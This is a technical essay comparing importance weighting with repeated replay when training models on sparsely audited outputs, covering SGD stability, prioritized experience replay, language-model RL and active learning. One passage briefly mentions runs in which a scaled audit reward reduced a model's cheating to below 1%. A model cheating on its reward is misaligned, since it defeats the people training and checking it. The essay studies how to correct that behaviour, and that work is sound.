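Suppose a linear model is trained on half the squared error, and an example's feature vector has length 1. If the current error is r, an ordinary step with learning rate 0.1 reduces it to 0.9r, and twenty such steps reduce it to 0.9²⁰ · r, or about 0.12r. One step with a weight of 20 subtracts 0.1 × 20 × r = 2r and leaves −r, an error of the same size in the opposite direction. Thirty ordinary steps leave about 0.04r, but one step with a weight of 30 leaves −2r, and each repeat of that step doubles the size of the error again.

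Large steps do less harm with cross-entropy because its gradient with respect to the score never exceeds 1, so a step can't push an example to the wrong side. A large step can still make the model far too confident. Suppose an example has a score of 0 (a probability of 50%) and the learning rate is 1. Twenty ordinary steps raise the score to about 3.0, or 95%. One step with a weight of 20 raises it to 10, or 99.995%, and also changes the scores of similar examples.

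### Updates that give one step the effect of many

*Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Karampatziakis and Langford, 2010) starts from the principle that an example with weight h should have the same effect as h ordinary copies. Multiplying the gradient by h violates this. In the example above, two steps with a weight of 10 leave an error of 0, while one step with a weight of 20 leaves −r.

Their solution is to split the update into a huge number of tiny steps and calculate directly where these would end. If h is the weight, η the learning rate and ‖x‖² the squared length of the features, n · h steps with learning rate η/n multiply the error by (1 − η‖x‖²/n)^(nh). As n grows, this factor approaches e^(−hη‖x‖²). The whole update is then

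new parameters = old parameters − (r/‖x‖²) · (1 − e^(−hη‖x‖²)) · x.

The factor is between 0 and 1 however large the weight is, so the error shrinks without changing sign. Two updates with a weight of 10 now have the same effect as one with a weight of 20. Karampatziakis and Langford also derive formulas for the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, and for several other losses.

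The implicit update, an older method used for comparison, takes the gradient at the end of the step instead of the start. For squared loss, it divides the error by 1 + hη‖x‖². This table gives the remaining error as a multiple of r, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Weight | One weighted step | That many ordinary steps | Importance-weight-aware update | Implicit update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
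| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| 30 | −2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Karampatziakis and Langford tested the updates on a problem that closely resembles an audit. An algorithm read a stream of texts once, chose the probability of requesting a label for each text, and weighted every labelled text by one divided by that probability. They used a linear model and four text collections. When they multiplied the gradient by the weight, on two collections the algorithm needed about twice as many labels as ordinary training on randomly chosen labels. With the importance-weight-aware or the implicit update, it needed fewer labels than ordinary training on all four, by factors between 1.8 and 7.6. The sampling plan was the same, so on those two collections the way the trainer applied the weight determined whether selective labelling reduced the number of labels needed.

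The updates also made the learning rate easier to choose, even when every weight was 1. For squared loss, 31% of the learning-rate schedules came within 0.1 points of the best accuracy, compared with 3% for ordinary gradient steps. For logistic loss, the shares were 11% and 5%. With the best schedule for each method, accuracy was about the same on two collections, and each method was more accurate on one of the other two.

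Chen and Orabona (2023), in *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates*, later proved that these updates have a better regret bound than plain gradient steps. Regret is the model's total loss over a sequence of examples minus the total loss of a fixed model chosen in hindsight. The proof requires a condition on the first and third derivatives of the loss. Squared loss always satisfies it, but logistic loss does so only for examples already on the correct side of the boundary. They also report that the updates are part of the default optimizer in Vowpal Wabbit, a widely used library for training linear models.

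The formulas require a linear model, in which all gradients of an example point in the direction of its features, so the trainer only needs to calculate how far to move the weights. In a deep network the direction changes after each small step, and this work gives no such shortcut. A trainer could still use the formulas for the last layer of a network if the earlier layers stay frozen.

### The noise around the same average

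An and colleagues compare replay and reweighting for a population with two groups. Group 1 has a share a₁ of the target population and a share f₁ of the data, and group 2 has shares a₂ and f₂. At each step SGD uses one example, and all members of a group have the same gradient, g₁ or g₂. Replay draws group 1 with probability a₁ and leaves the gradient alone. Reweighting draws it with probability f₁ and multiplies the gradient by a₁/f₁. Both average a₁g₁ + a₂g₂, but their variances are

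replay: a₁a₂ · ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

reweighting: f₁f₂ · ‖(a₁/f₁)g₁ − (a₂/f₂)g₂‖².

In the audit of 10,000 outputs, the audited group makes up 5% of the data and 51% of the total weight. Scaled to average 1, the weights of 20 and 1 become 10.3 and 0.51. If both groups have the same gradient, replay has no noise, because it doesn't matter which group SGD draws. Under reweighting, each step is either about half or about ten times the correct length, and its standard deviation is 2.1 times the length of the gradient. Near a minimum, where the two groups' weighted gradients cancel, the variance under reweighting is a₁a₂/(f₁f₂) = 5.3 times the variance under replay, where f₁ and f₂ are the groups' shares of the data and a₁ and a₂ are their shares of the total weight.

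*Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014) points out that weighting makes the gradients of a rare class huge, whereas drawing the class more often leaves their size unchanged. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) says that oversampling is more stable in practice because its variance is smaller.

Reweighting can also have lower variance than resampling. In the audit that split 500 checks evenly between 1,000 flagged outputs and 9,000 others, the flagged outputs make up half the data but should count for only 10%. Near a minimum, the ratio is then 0.09/0.25, or 0.36, so reweighting has about a third of the variance of replay. This is because the flagged outputs have large gradients there, since 10% of the population has to balance the other 90%, and the audit already draws them often. Resampling is therefore less noisy when the weights enlarge a small group in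 the data, as with a uniform audit mixed with cheap labels, but it can be noisier when the auditor has deliberately oversampled suspicious outputs.

### The largest stable learning rate

Noise matters most when it can move training away from a good solution. An and colleagues study this in a model with a single parameter θ. Group 1's loss is lowest at θ = −1 and nearly flat to the right of 0. Group 2's loss is lowest at θ = 1 and nearly flat to the left of 0. The combined loss has two minima, and the one at θ = 1 is better if group 2 makes up more than half of the target population.

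They then ask whether SGD stays near θ = 1 once it gets there. Let a be group 2's target share and f its share of the data. Training is stable if the expected squared distance from the minimum doesn't grow, which gives these conditions:

replay: (1 − ηa)² + η²a(1 − a) ≤ 1

reweighting: (1 − ηa)² + η²a²(1 − f)/f ≤ 1.

The first term in each condition comes from the average step and the second from the noise. Multiplying out the conditions gives η ≤ 2 for replay and η ≤ 2f/a for reweighting, which is 2 divided by the weight. These limits are for a curvature of 1, and both are inversely proportional to the curvature. With a weight of 20, the reweighting limit is 0.1, the learning rate at which the error in the opening example jumped from r to −r.

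Suppose group 2 makes up 60% of the target population and 10% of the data, so its weight is 6 and its largest stable learning rate is 1/3. Training starts at θ = 1.1 with a learning rate of 0.5, which is above that limit. Each draw from group 2 multiplies the distance from 1 by 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. The parameter moves to 0.8, then 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2, which is in the other valley. Group 2's loss is flat there, so its examples no longer move the parameter, and the many examples from group 1 bring it to −1. With replay at the same learning rate, each draw from group 2 halves the distance from 1, and training settles at the better minimum.

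This calculation uses one example per step, but real training uses batches. If the trainer averages the loss over each batch, the same condition gives the following limits for the audit, using the two groups' shares from above.

| Batch size | Largest stable learning rate, reweighting | Largest stable learning rate, replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

At a batch size of 50, the advantage of replay shrinks from a factor of 10 to about 1.4. But this assumes that all audited outputs affect the same parameter, so that a batch with two or three of them averages their effects. If each output instead affected its own separate parameters, a larger batch would raise both limits equally and the factor of 10 would remain. A large network is probably somewhere in between, and no one seems to have measured where.

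With cross-entropy, a large weight is most likely to destabilize training at the start. The curvature of this loss is 0.25 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 50%, and 0.001 when the probability is 99.9%. A weight of 20 raises the second figure to only 0.02, so a weight that destabilizes an untrained model can be harmless to one that already fits the example. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) makes a similar argument for a sampler that draws some CIFAR-10 pictures rarely and gives their loss a larger weight to compensate. In one version, wrongly labelled pictures had an average weight of 4.5, and the mean squared length of the first steps was close to three times that of ordinary training. The remedy was a warm-up that raised the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.1 over the first five epochs, and with it every run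 converged. The warm-up did not change the weights or the sampling, so the expected gradient stayed the same.

Trainers can also reduce the weight itself. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) compares two weightings on four problems with very unequal class sizes. Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency didn't always improve plain SGD, while weighting by the inverse square root did so consistently. The loss sometimes spiked even with the square-root weights. One of the networks with spikes was trained on the full dataset at every step, so sampling noise can't have caused its spikes. For the audit, the square root would replace 20 with 4.5, but it would bias the loss estimate toward the cheap labels. Gradient clipping, which caps the length of a step, also reduces the effect of a large weight, whether or not the trainer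 intends it. So do adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which strongly damp a rare large gradient, as Kar showed for rare words in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026).

### Which minimum training settles in

A small enough learning rate makes both minima stable under both methods, but An and colleagues show that reweighting can still end in the wrong one. At a small learning rate, SGD behaves like gradient descent with random noise added. It can leave a minimum if enough of the noise happens to push in the same direction, and in the long run it spends most of its time where the minimum is deep and the noise is weak.

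With resampling, the gradient noise is about equally strong around both minima, so training favors the deeper one. With reweighting, the noise is much stronger around the underrepresented group's minimum, because that group's examples are drawn rarely and their gradients carry a large weight. Training then tends to settle in the overrepresented group's minimum, even if it is shallower.

We can calculate the difference for valleys with straight sides, where the gradient has a constant size of 1. With the 60% and 10% shares from before, the noise variance under replay is 0.24 in both valleys. Under reweighting, it is 3.24 in the better valley and 0.018 in the worse one. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the noise in the updates by the same factor in both valleys, so the imbalance remains. It also makes escapes far rarer, so a short run with a small learning rate mostly ends in whichever valley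 it reached first.

This result depends on gradients that don't vanish at the minimum. In a network that fits every training example, all gradients shrink toward zero, and the noise of both methods shrinks with them. So for overparameterized networks, the difference in noise probably matters most before the network has fitted its data, when it helps determine which solution the network approaches. The stability condition still applies even when the gradients vanish, because it depends on the curvature.

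### Tests on bank customers, house prices and value prediction

An and colleagues tested whether the difference appears in real data. They first predicted which customers would respond to a bank's marketing campaign and measured ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. After 5 epochs, over 10 runs, the score was 0.928 without any correction, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with replay. Replay reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs by a third, compared with 4% for weights. Replay also did better than weights at predicting house prices, a regression task.

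The last test comes from reinforcement learning. The model had to predict the value of states, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from each state onward under a target policy, using data collected by a different policy. If the target policy takes an action with probability 90% and the data-collecting policy took it with probability 10%, the importance weight of that step is 9. The trainer can multiply the update by 9 or draw the step 9 times as often from the stored data, which is the idea behind weighted sampling from a replay buffer. Resampling again gave better predictions. Because the problem was small, the test demonstrates the effect but doesn't measure its size in practice.

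These results come from only five epochs of training, and replay's late collapse on CelebA and CivilComments shows that an early advantage may not last. An and colleagues also don't report tuning the learning rate separately for each method, although their theory implies that reweighting needs a lower one. If both methods ran at a rate that suits replay, the test would show that reweighting is harder to tune, but not that a well-tuned weighted model is worse. The proofs use one parameter, two groups and plain SGD, while the bank and housing experiments used Adam, to which the limits of 2 and 2 divided by the weight don't apply.

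ROC-AUC may also hide part of the weights' effect in this test. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. When the model is simple, raising the weight of the rare class mainly adds the same amount to every score.

Large weights can also do worse for reasons unrelated to step size. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, giving pneumonia cases 99 times the weight of other classes. Networks trained without weights, whose predictions the researchers adjusted afterwards, had a lower loss on the same weighted measure at every epoch and in every run. The researchers attribute this to a weaker incentive to learn. With a weight of 99, a model can already achieve a fairly low loss by predicting a high probability of pneumonia for almost everyone, so telling patients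 apart reduces the loss by less. Replay has the same expected loss, so it should weaken this incentive just as much.

### Comparing the methods at equal compute

Repeating an example 20 times takes 20 gradient evaluations, because the parameters change between steps and the gradient has to be recomputed, while a single weighted step takes only one. In the audit, an epoch takes 10,000 evaluations with reweighting and 19,500 with replay, so comparing the two after the same number of epochs gives replay nearly twice as much training.

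For a fair comparison, the trainer can limit replay to 10,000 draws per epoch, still in the proportion of 20 to 1. Each audited output then appears about 10 times per epoch, and only about 40% of the unaudited ones appear at all. Replay now uses the same compute and makes the same expected progress as reweighting with weights that average 1, so the two methods differ only in noise. Near the minimum, reweighting would need 5.3 times as large a batch, and proportionally more evaluations per step, to match the variance of replay. Under the assumptions of the two-group model, replay therefore takes less compute for a uniform audit, even though each copy requires a full evaluation. By the same calculation, reweighting takes less compute for the audit that favored flagged outputs.

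*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) links lower noise to a higher risk of overfitting. It shows that when language models are trained on many languages, most of which have little text, drawing the rare languages more often converges faster than weighting their loss but is more likely to overfit. The paper's method, Cooldown, starts with heavy replay of the rare languages and gradually reduces it. An audit could use the same schedule, but each reduction would also lower the audited outputs' share of the expected gradient unless the trainer raised their weight to compensate.

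Undersampling requires the least computation, with 975 evaluations per epoch. But Karampatziakis and Langford found that keeping examples in proportion to their weights and discarding the rest generally lowers performance, which agrees with the calculations for models that can't fit all their data.

Mixing repetition and weighting often gives most of the benefit for much less compute. In the squared-loss example with a learning rate of 0.1, five steps with a weight of 4 leave an error of 0.6⁵ · r, or 0.08r, while 20 ordinary steps leave 0.12r and take four times the compute. The product of learning rate and weight is 0.4 in each of the five steps, and the error changes sign only when that product exceeds 1. A trainer can therefore choose the largest weight that keeps the product of weight, learning rate and curvature clearly below 1 and cover the rest with copies. The curvature changes during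 training, so the trainer would have to measure it or find a safe weight by trial, starting with small weights in the early steps.

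## Evidence from replay in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers have trained on stored examples since the early 1990s, and some have directly compared repeating examples with weighting them. Their setting differs from the image experiments because the model produces its own training data and changes its behavior as it learns.

### How a replay buffer works

In reinforcement learning, each step an agent takes in its environment yields a transition, which consists of the state the agent was in, its action, the reward and the next state. A replay buffer stores transitions so that the trainer can reuse them. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) describes the usual design as a fixed-size queue in which new transitions overwrite the oldest, and from which the trainer draws small random batches. DQN (deep Q-network), an algorithm that learned to play Atari video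 games, keeps the last million transitions and trains on a batch of 32 after every four new ones. Each transition therefore contributes to eight updates on average.

DQN and its relatives use the temporal-difference error to train a value function, which predicts the total reward the agent will collect from a given point on. If the agent predicted 5 points, then earned 1 and now predicts 7 more, the error is 3. The prediction for the next state comes from the network itself, so the training targets change as the network learns. Even a network that fits its current targets perfectly will be wrong about later ones, so the replay buffer is something between a fixed pool and a stream of fresh data.

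### Replaying surprising transitions more often

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, changed DQN so that it draws transitions with large errors more often. Each transition i gets a priority pᵢ, for example the size of its last error plus a small constant, and the trainer draws it with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σ pₖ^α.

Prioritized Experience Replay draws stored transitions with unequal probabilities, which changes the expected gradient. To correct for this, it multiplies each update by a weight of (1/(N·P(i)))^β, where N is the number of stored transitions, P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i, and β sets the strength of the correction. It then divides all the weights by the largest one, so that no weight exceeds 1.

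With α = 0.6, a transition with an error of 1 is drawn four times as often as one with an error of 0.1. At the start of training, β is 0.4 and the importance weights correct only part of this difference, so the first transition has 2.3 times as much influence relative to the second as it would under uniform sampling. By the end, β has risen to 1 and the first transition's weight is a quarter of the second's. The expected gradient is then the same as under uniform sampling, apart from its overall scale, but the high-error transition contributes four small steps instead of one large one. An importance weight of 20 does the reverse by combining many small steps into one large one.

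On 49 Atari games, prioritized replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of the human level and improved 41 of the games. With an improved version of DQN, it raised the median over 57 games from 111% to 128%, and the agent needed less than half the training time to match its performance without prioritization. These scores come from one training run per game. Schaul and colleagues also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, because sampling transitions with large errors more often makes the typical gradient larger. Replay therefore has the stability problem too, though a factor of four is modest.

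"Prioritized Experience Replay" reports a smaller test that varied the importance-sampling correction on a few games. Full correction throughout training slowed early learning compared with no correction, but it reduced the risk of settling too soon on a poor strategy and sometimes led to better final scores. On average, fully corrected prioritized replay outperformed uniform replay. Because the two have the same expected gradient up to scale, the gain must come from the size and noise of the steps.

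Schaul and colleagues also tried their method on an ordinary classification problem. They removed 99% of the training images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and kept the test set balanced. A network that drew images uniformly and multiplied the loss on the rare digits by 100 had the lowest test error. Prioritized drawing, which had no information about the imbalance, came close to it and clearly beat uniform drawing without weights. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, choosing from six values. This suggests that even a large weight can be used safely when the learning rate is well tuned, although each result is the median of only three runs.

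### When a changed loss can replace the buffer's priorities

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, proved a general version of the equality between replay and reweighting. Drawing transitions with uneven priorities under one loss gives the same expected gradient as drawing them uniformly under a second loss, if the second loss's gradient on each transition is the first's multiplied by that transition's relative priority. The priority can depend on the current error. For example, the gradient of the absolute error is always +1 or −1, so drawing transitions in proportion to the size of their errors gives an average gradient that points the same way as the squared error's gradient under uniform drawing.

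The theorem shows that prioritized replay with a squared-error loss in effect minimizes the error raised to the power 2 + α − αβ. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4 the power is 2.36, which gives outliers too much weight and biases the predictions away from the average. At β = 1 the power is exactly 2 and the bias disappears.

They also proved that, among all pairs of a loss and a sampling scheme with the same expected gradient, the noise is lowest under pure replay, where every sampled transition produces a step of the same size and only the sampling frequency varies. This advantage can be negligible in practice, so they built a matched pair of methods to measure it. One samples large errors more often, while the other samples uniformly but uses a loss that gives large errors a correspondingly larger gradient.

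Non-uniform sampling and the modified loss performed about equally well on five simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, non-uniform sampling scored 7,856 and the modified loss scored 8,266, with overlapping confidence intervals. The algorithm with neither change scored 6,438. The benefit therefore came from the change in the expected gradient, and modifying the loss was enough to obtain the full benefit through the end of training. This is evidence against the common claim that the effect of importance weights fades during training while the effect of resampling lasts, at least for networks whose targets keep changing.

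The result on ten Atari games was different. Uneven sampling improved on the basic algorithm by a median of 24%, and the changed loss by only 7%. Fujimoto and colleagues note that some Atari games have rare rewards and long delays. An expert's catch in an audit is also rare, so Atari may be the closer comparison. But ten games are too few to separate the effect of rarity from the other differences between the two sets of tasks.

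### Resampling against weighting in value prediction

Schlegel, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Resampling for Off-policy Prediction*, ran the most direct comparison. As in An and colleagues' test of value prediction, they estimated the rewards of one policy (a rule that gives each action a probability) from transitions produced by another. They either multiplied each update by the ratio of the action's probabilities under the two policies, or sampled transitions in proportion to that ratio and left the updates unweighted.

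Resampling from a buffer has the same expected update as weighting the whole buffer with ratios normalized to add up to 1. This update differs slightly from the exact correction, but the difference shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of the buffer, and multiplying the update by the average ratio removes it. Schlegel and colleagues prove that resampling has lower variance when the size of an update is unrelated to its ratio. They expect this condition to hold early in training, when the network's errors are all similar in size. The condition can fail later, and it does fail in the two-group calculation for audits that favor flagged outputs.

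| Test | Importance ratios | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walk along a chain of 8 states, 100 runs | 9 or 1/9 | Resampling had much lower variance early on; both were near zero after convergence |
| Grid of four rooms, 25 runs | Large in 25 of the states | Resampling learned faster and worked at more learning rates |
| Car simulator with a convolutional network, 10 runs | Up to about 1,000 | Resampling had the lowest error and avoided some of the instability of weights |

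In a continuous version of the four rooms, resampling's advantage depended on the data. When only a few scattered states had extreme ratios, the model could generalize from neighboring states, and weighting did nearly as well. Clipping the ratios also made weighting much better in the grid, where the resulting bias did little harm.

These tests measured the speed and stability of learning from a moving window of recent data, not how long the effect of either correction lasts. They also show a limit that resampling shares with weighting. When a few ratios are large, the trainer draws the same transitions repeatedly, so the buffer holds less information than its size suggests. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σρᵢ)²/Σρᵢ², where ρᵢ is the weight of example i. In the audit with 500 outputs at weight 20 and 9,500 at weight 1, the 10,000 outputs are worth about as much as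 1,815 equally weighted ones under either method.

### Overfitting to the earliest data

Replay can also do lasting damage. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. They let it collect 100 transitions, updated it 100,000 times on those, and then returned to normal training with one update per step. After almost a million new transitions, the agent still had not recovered.

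The same algorithm also performed poorly in a milder, more realistic version with nine updates per step. Nikishin and colleagues then gave the data this agent had collected to an untrained network, which learned quickly. The data were good enough, so the poor performance came from the effect of heavy replay on the first network.

If a buffer keeps everything, the oldest data also gets replayed the most. With one uniform draw for each new transition, an item that arrives after 1% of training is drawn about 4.6 times on average by the end, while one that arrives halfway is drawn about 0.7 times. The expected number of draws is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the buffer's final size to its size when the item arrived. In an audit that runs alongside training, the expert's first few catches would be repeated most, though they come from a version of the model that training soon replaces.

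Nikishin and colleagues address the problem by periodically resetting the last layers of the network while keeping the buffer. For the robot tasks, resets raised a typical score from 501 to 656. The benefit grew with the number of updates per step and exceeded 100% at 32 updates. L2 regularization and dropout did not solve the problem. Neither did prioritized replay, since an Atari agent that already used it still gained from resets. In one task with rare rewards, the agent learned nothing without a reset, even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its stored attempts.

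Their explanation, overfitting to early data, has since become less favored. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that later researchers prefer causes they can measure inside the network, such as units that stop responding or parameters that grow too large. Under either explanation, a trainer who repeats a handful of early catches from an audit thousands of times may end up with a network that learns less from later ones.

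### What replay does to an audited output

Value functions learn from errors, but language models usually learn through a policy gradient, which directly raises or lowers the probability of an output according to its reward. So it matters a great deal whether the expert approved or rejected the output.

Take a single output with probability q, and let the model have one adjustable number z, the log-odds of writing that output, so that q = e^z/(1 + e^z). Each time the trainer uses the output with reward A and learning rate η, z changes by

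η · A · (1 − q).

For a rewarded output, the factor 1 − q shrinks to zero as the output becomes certain, so repetition has less and less effect. If the output is penalized instead, q falls and 1 − q rises toward 1, so the push against the output gets slightly stronger as it becomes rarer and never stops.

Fresh outputs avoid this problem because the model writes an output less often as its probability q falls. The expected push contains another factor of q, so at a probability of 0.02 it is about an eighth of what it was at 0.2. A stored output keeps being replayed however unlikely it has become. The usual correction multiplies the push by the ratio of the output's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. If that probability has fallen from 0.2 to 0.02, the ratio is 0.1, and the push falls from 0.8η to about 0.1η, which is also an eightfold drop.

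This table follows an output that starts at 20%, with a reward of +1 or −1 and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Repeats | Rewarded, no correction | Penalized, no correction | Penalized, with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 49% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 88% | 0.0015% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 94% | Below one in a billion | 1.0% |

Without the correction, each repeat lowers the log-odds of the penalized output by almost the same amount, whereas with it they fall only with the logarithm of the number of repeats, much as margins grow under cross-entropy. The uncorrected updates do no harm in this tiny model because the output is unwanted anyway. In a real network, the same parameters also produce other outputs, so updates that never shrink would probably also make good outputs that resemble the rejected one less likely.

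Repeated training can reproduce the scaled reward of −19 from the first section. Training on the caught output once with the uncorrected reward of 1 and 20 times with a correction of −1 adds up to −19, as long as the output's probability hardly changes between updates. Large learning rates or long replay break this equality.

Clipping can make repeated updates weaker than the single weighted update they replace. Many trainers use a version of PPO (proximal policy optimization), which sets the gradient for a penalized output to zero once the ratio of its current probability to its stored one falls below 1 − ε, where ε is often 0.2. In the example, one step with a weight of 20 lowers the output's probability from 20% to 4.8%, because the ratio is still 1 when the trainer computes the gradient. Twenty clipped repeats lower it only to 15.7%, because those after the fourth have no effect. The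 trainer could store the new probability and start again, but that removes the correction for the output's age and moves the result back toward the uncorrected one.

### Weights and ratios on fresh language-model outputs

Several recent studies apply weights to outputs that a language model has just written. To keep a model from forgetting rare ways of solving a problem, *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) multiplies GRPO's scores for a group of answers by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers in the group. With γ = 1, a group with one correct answer out of eight has seven times the weight of a group with seven correct.

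On a model with 7 billion parameters, this raised the share of math problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. The gains were 3.2 and 3.6 points with two variants of GRPO. The weights still had an effect at the end of training. But they are not importance weights, because they are designed to shift the expected gradient toward difficult prompts.

Weighting can affect only the outputs a model produces. Suppose half of a model's answers to a prompt are correct and 2% use one unusual correct method. Plyusov and colleagues' formula gives an 84% chance that a group of eight answers produces an update but doesn't include that method. The update then tends to shift probability toward the correct answers that did appear. Useful examples are missing even more often when an expert audits only some outputs. If 2% of outputs are bad and the expert audits 5% of all outputs, only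 about one group of eight in 125 contains a bad output that the expert has caught.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied how rare a behavior can be and still be learned. They rewarded models only for writing an exact movie quote. A model that started with a probability of about 3.5% learned it after 40 steps without visible progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Model size may explain part of the difference, but models first trained to avoid the quote also failed.

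Suppose only an expert could recognize a good behavior that appears in 3.5% of outputs. Auditing 5% of outputs would then reveal it in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 outputs. Scaling its reward by 20 keeps the average correct but doesn't make the signal more frequent. This is the strongest case for storing audited outputs, because the trainer can reuse a rare success many times, and the update from a rewarded output shrinks as the model learns it.

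The ratio of probabilities matters even without stored data. *Sparse-RL* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by letting the model write its answers with a compressed record of the text so far, but training uses the full record, so the same text gets different probabilities. The paper splits the full correction into two factors, one for this mismatch and one for the updates to the model since it wrote the answer. With only the correction for updates, a 7-billion-parameter model began to lose reward after about 200 steps, and its gradients spiked.

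| Model and compression method | No compression | Compressed, mismatch uncorrected | Compressed, mismatch corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, R-KV | 35.4 | 22.3 | 36.2 |
| 7 billion parameters, R-KV | 53.1 | 45.1 | 51.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, SnapKV | 53.1 | 34.0 | 48.5 |

The scores are averages over seven sets of math problems. Luo and colleagues' correction removes a whole answer if any of its tokens was nearly impossible under the full record, and weights the tokens of the remaining answers by their ratios. The main comparison uses removal and weighting together, so it can't show which had the larger effect.

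### Replaying stored language-model outputs

*Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies prioritized replay to language models and vision-language models, building on the sampling rule and correction weights of Schaul and colleagues. Those weights correct for how often the trainer samples an output, but correcting for changes in the model since it generated the output also requires the ratio of the output's new probability to its old one.

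That ratio is hard to use for long texts. If each token in a 500-token output has become 1% less likely, the probability of the whole output has dropped to 0.7% of its old value, and the correction leaves the output with almost no influence on training. If each token has become 1% more likely, the ratio is about 145. Luo and colleagues' training objective, like others based on GRPO, applies the ratio to each token separately, which avoids such extreme values but no longer exactly corrects for the whole output. An audited output that stays in a buffer for long is therefore likely either to have almost no effect under the exact correction or to push the model in the wrong direction without it. Storing outputs briefly and repeating them a few times soon after the expert's verdict avoids most of both problems.

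None of these language-model studies compares a reward scaled by 1/p with repeated training on the audited outputs. The Countdown-Code runs, in which the scaled reward brought cheating below 1%, used only fresh outputs. Schlegel and colleagues compared importance weighting with resampling, but both their policies stayed fixed, so their agents never stopped producing the behavior the trainer was correcting for.

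## Studies in which only a few examples get an expensive label

Supervised learning matches a random audit more closely, because the examples don't change as the model learns. Researchers in active learning study which unlabelled examples to send to a person when there are far too many to label them all. A uniform audit is the simplest case, in which the examples are chosen purely at random.

### Buying labels with known probabilities

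Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) designed the kind of labelling scheme that Karampatziakis and Langford later tested on streams of text. The algorithm in their paper, *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, uses the example and all earlier labels to calculate p, the probability of requesting a label, and weights each labelled example by 1/p. It then chooses the candidate model with the lowest weighted loss. Because it sets p before it sees the label, the weighted loss of any fixed model is unbiased, as in the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

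"Importance Weighted Active Learning" proved that if the probability of labeling an example never falls below some minimum, p_min, the method converges to the best candidate model, even when no candidate fits the data perfectly. Some earlier methods could miss the best model even with unlimited labels. In the worst case, the method needs 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary training, or 800 times as many when p_min is 5%. This is far too pessimistic for a uniform audit, where the audited outputs are an ordinary random sample and each label is as useful as any other random label.

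The rule for choosing p limits the effect of large weights. The algorithm keeps every candidate whose weighted loss is close to the lowest so far. For a new example, p is the largest difference in loss between any two remaining candidates, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weight is 1/p, so a single label can never shift the comparison between two candidates by more than 1. When p is 0.05, for example, the weight is 20, but it multiplies a difference of at most 0.05. A uniform 5% audit gives a weight of 20 even to outputs on which two models disagree completely, so one label can shift the comparison by 20.

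The rule seems useless for a network that can fit any labels. For every possible prediction on the next example, some setting of the network's parameters makes that prediction and still fits all the labels so far. The candidates' predictions therefore always differ completely, and the algorithm would request every label. Beygelzimer and colleagues tested only linear classifiers and decision trees. On 2,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, reduced to 25 features each, the algorithm requested fewer than a third of the labels, and the resulting linear classifier did about as well as one trained on all of them.

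In another test, the disagreement among ten decision trees determined p, with a minimum of 10%. On five standard datasets, the method requested between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error rate ranged from 3.1 points below to 0.8 points above that of training on every label. The researchers applied the weights through rejection sampling, keeping each labelled example with a probability proportional to its weight and training on the kept examples without weights. This is a form of undersampling, and it discards labels that the trainer has already paid for.

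### When correcting the bias makes a network worse

Many active learners draw from a fixed pool and never label the same example twice. The simple weight of one divided by the selection probability is then no longer correct, because later draws can't reach the examples that the learner has already labelled. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived a weight that removes the bias:

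1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1).

N is the size of the pool, M the total number of labels, m the position of the draw, and q the probability with which the learner picked this example at that draw. In a uniform audit, q is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. When each of the 500 draws instead picks a flagged output with probability one half, the weight at the first draw is 0.24 for a flagged output and 1.76 for an unflagged one. By the last draw, the weights are about 0.16 and 1.84. The simpler formula gave 0.2 and 1.8 for every draw.

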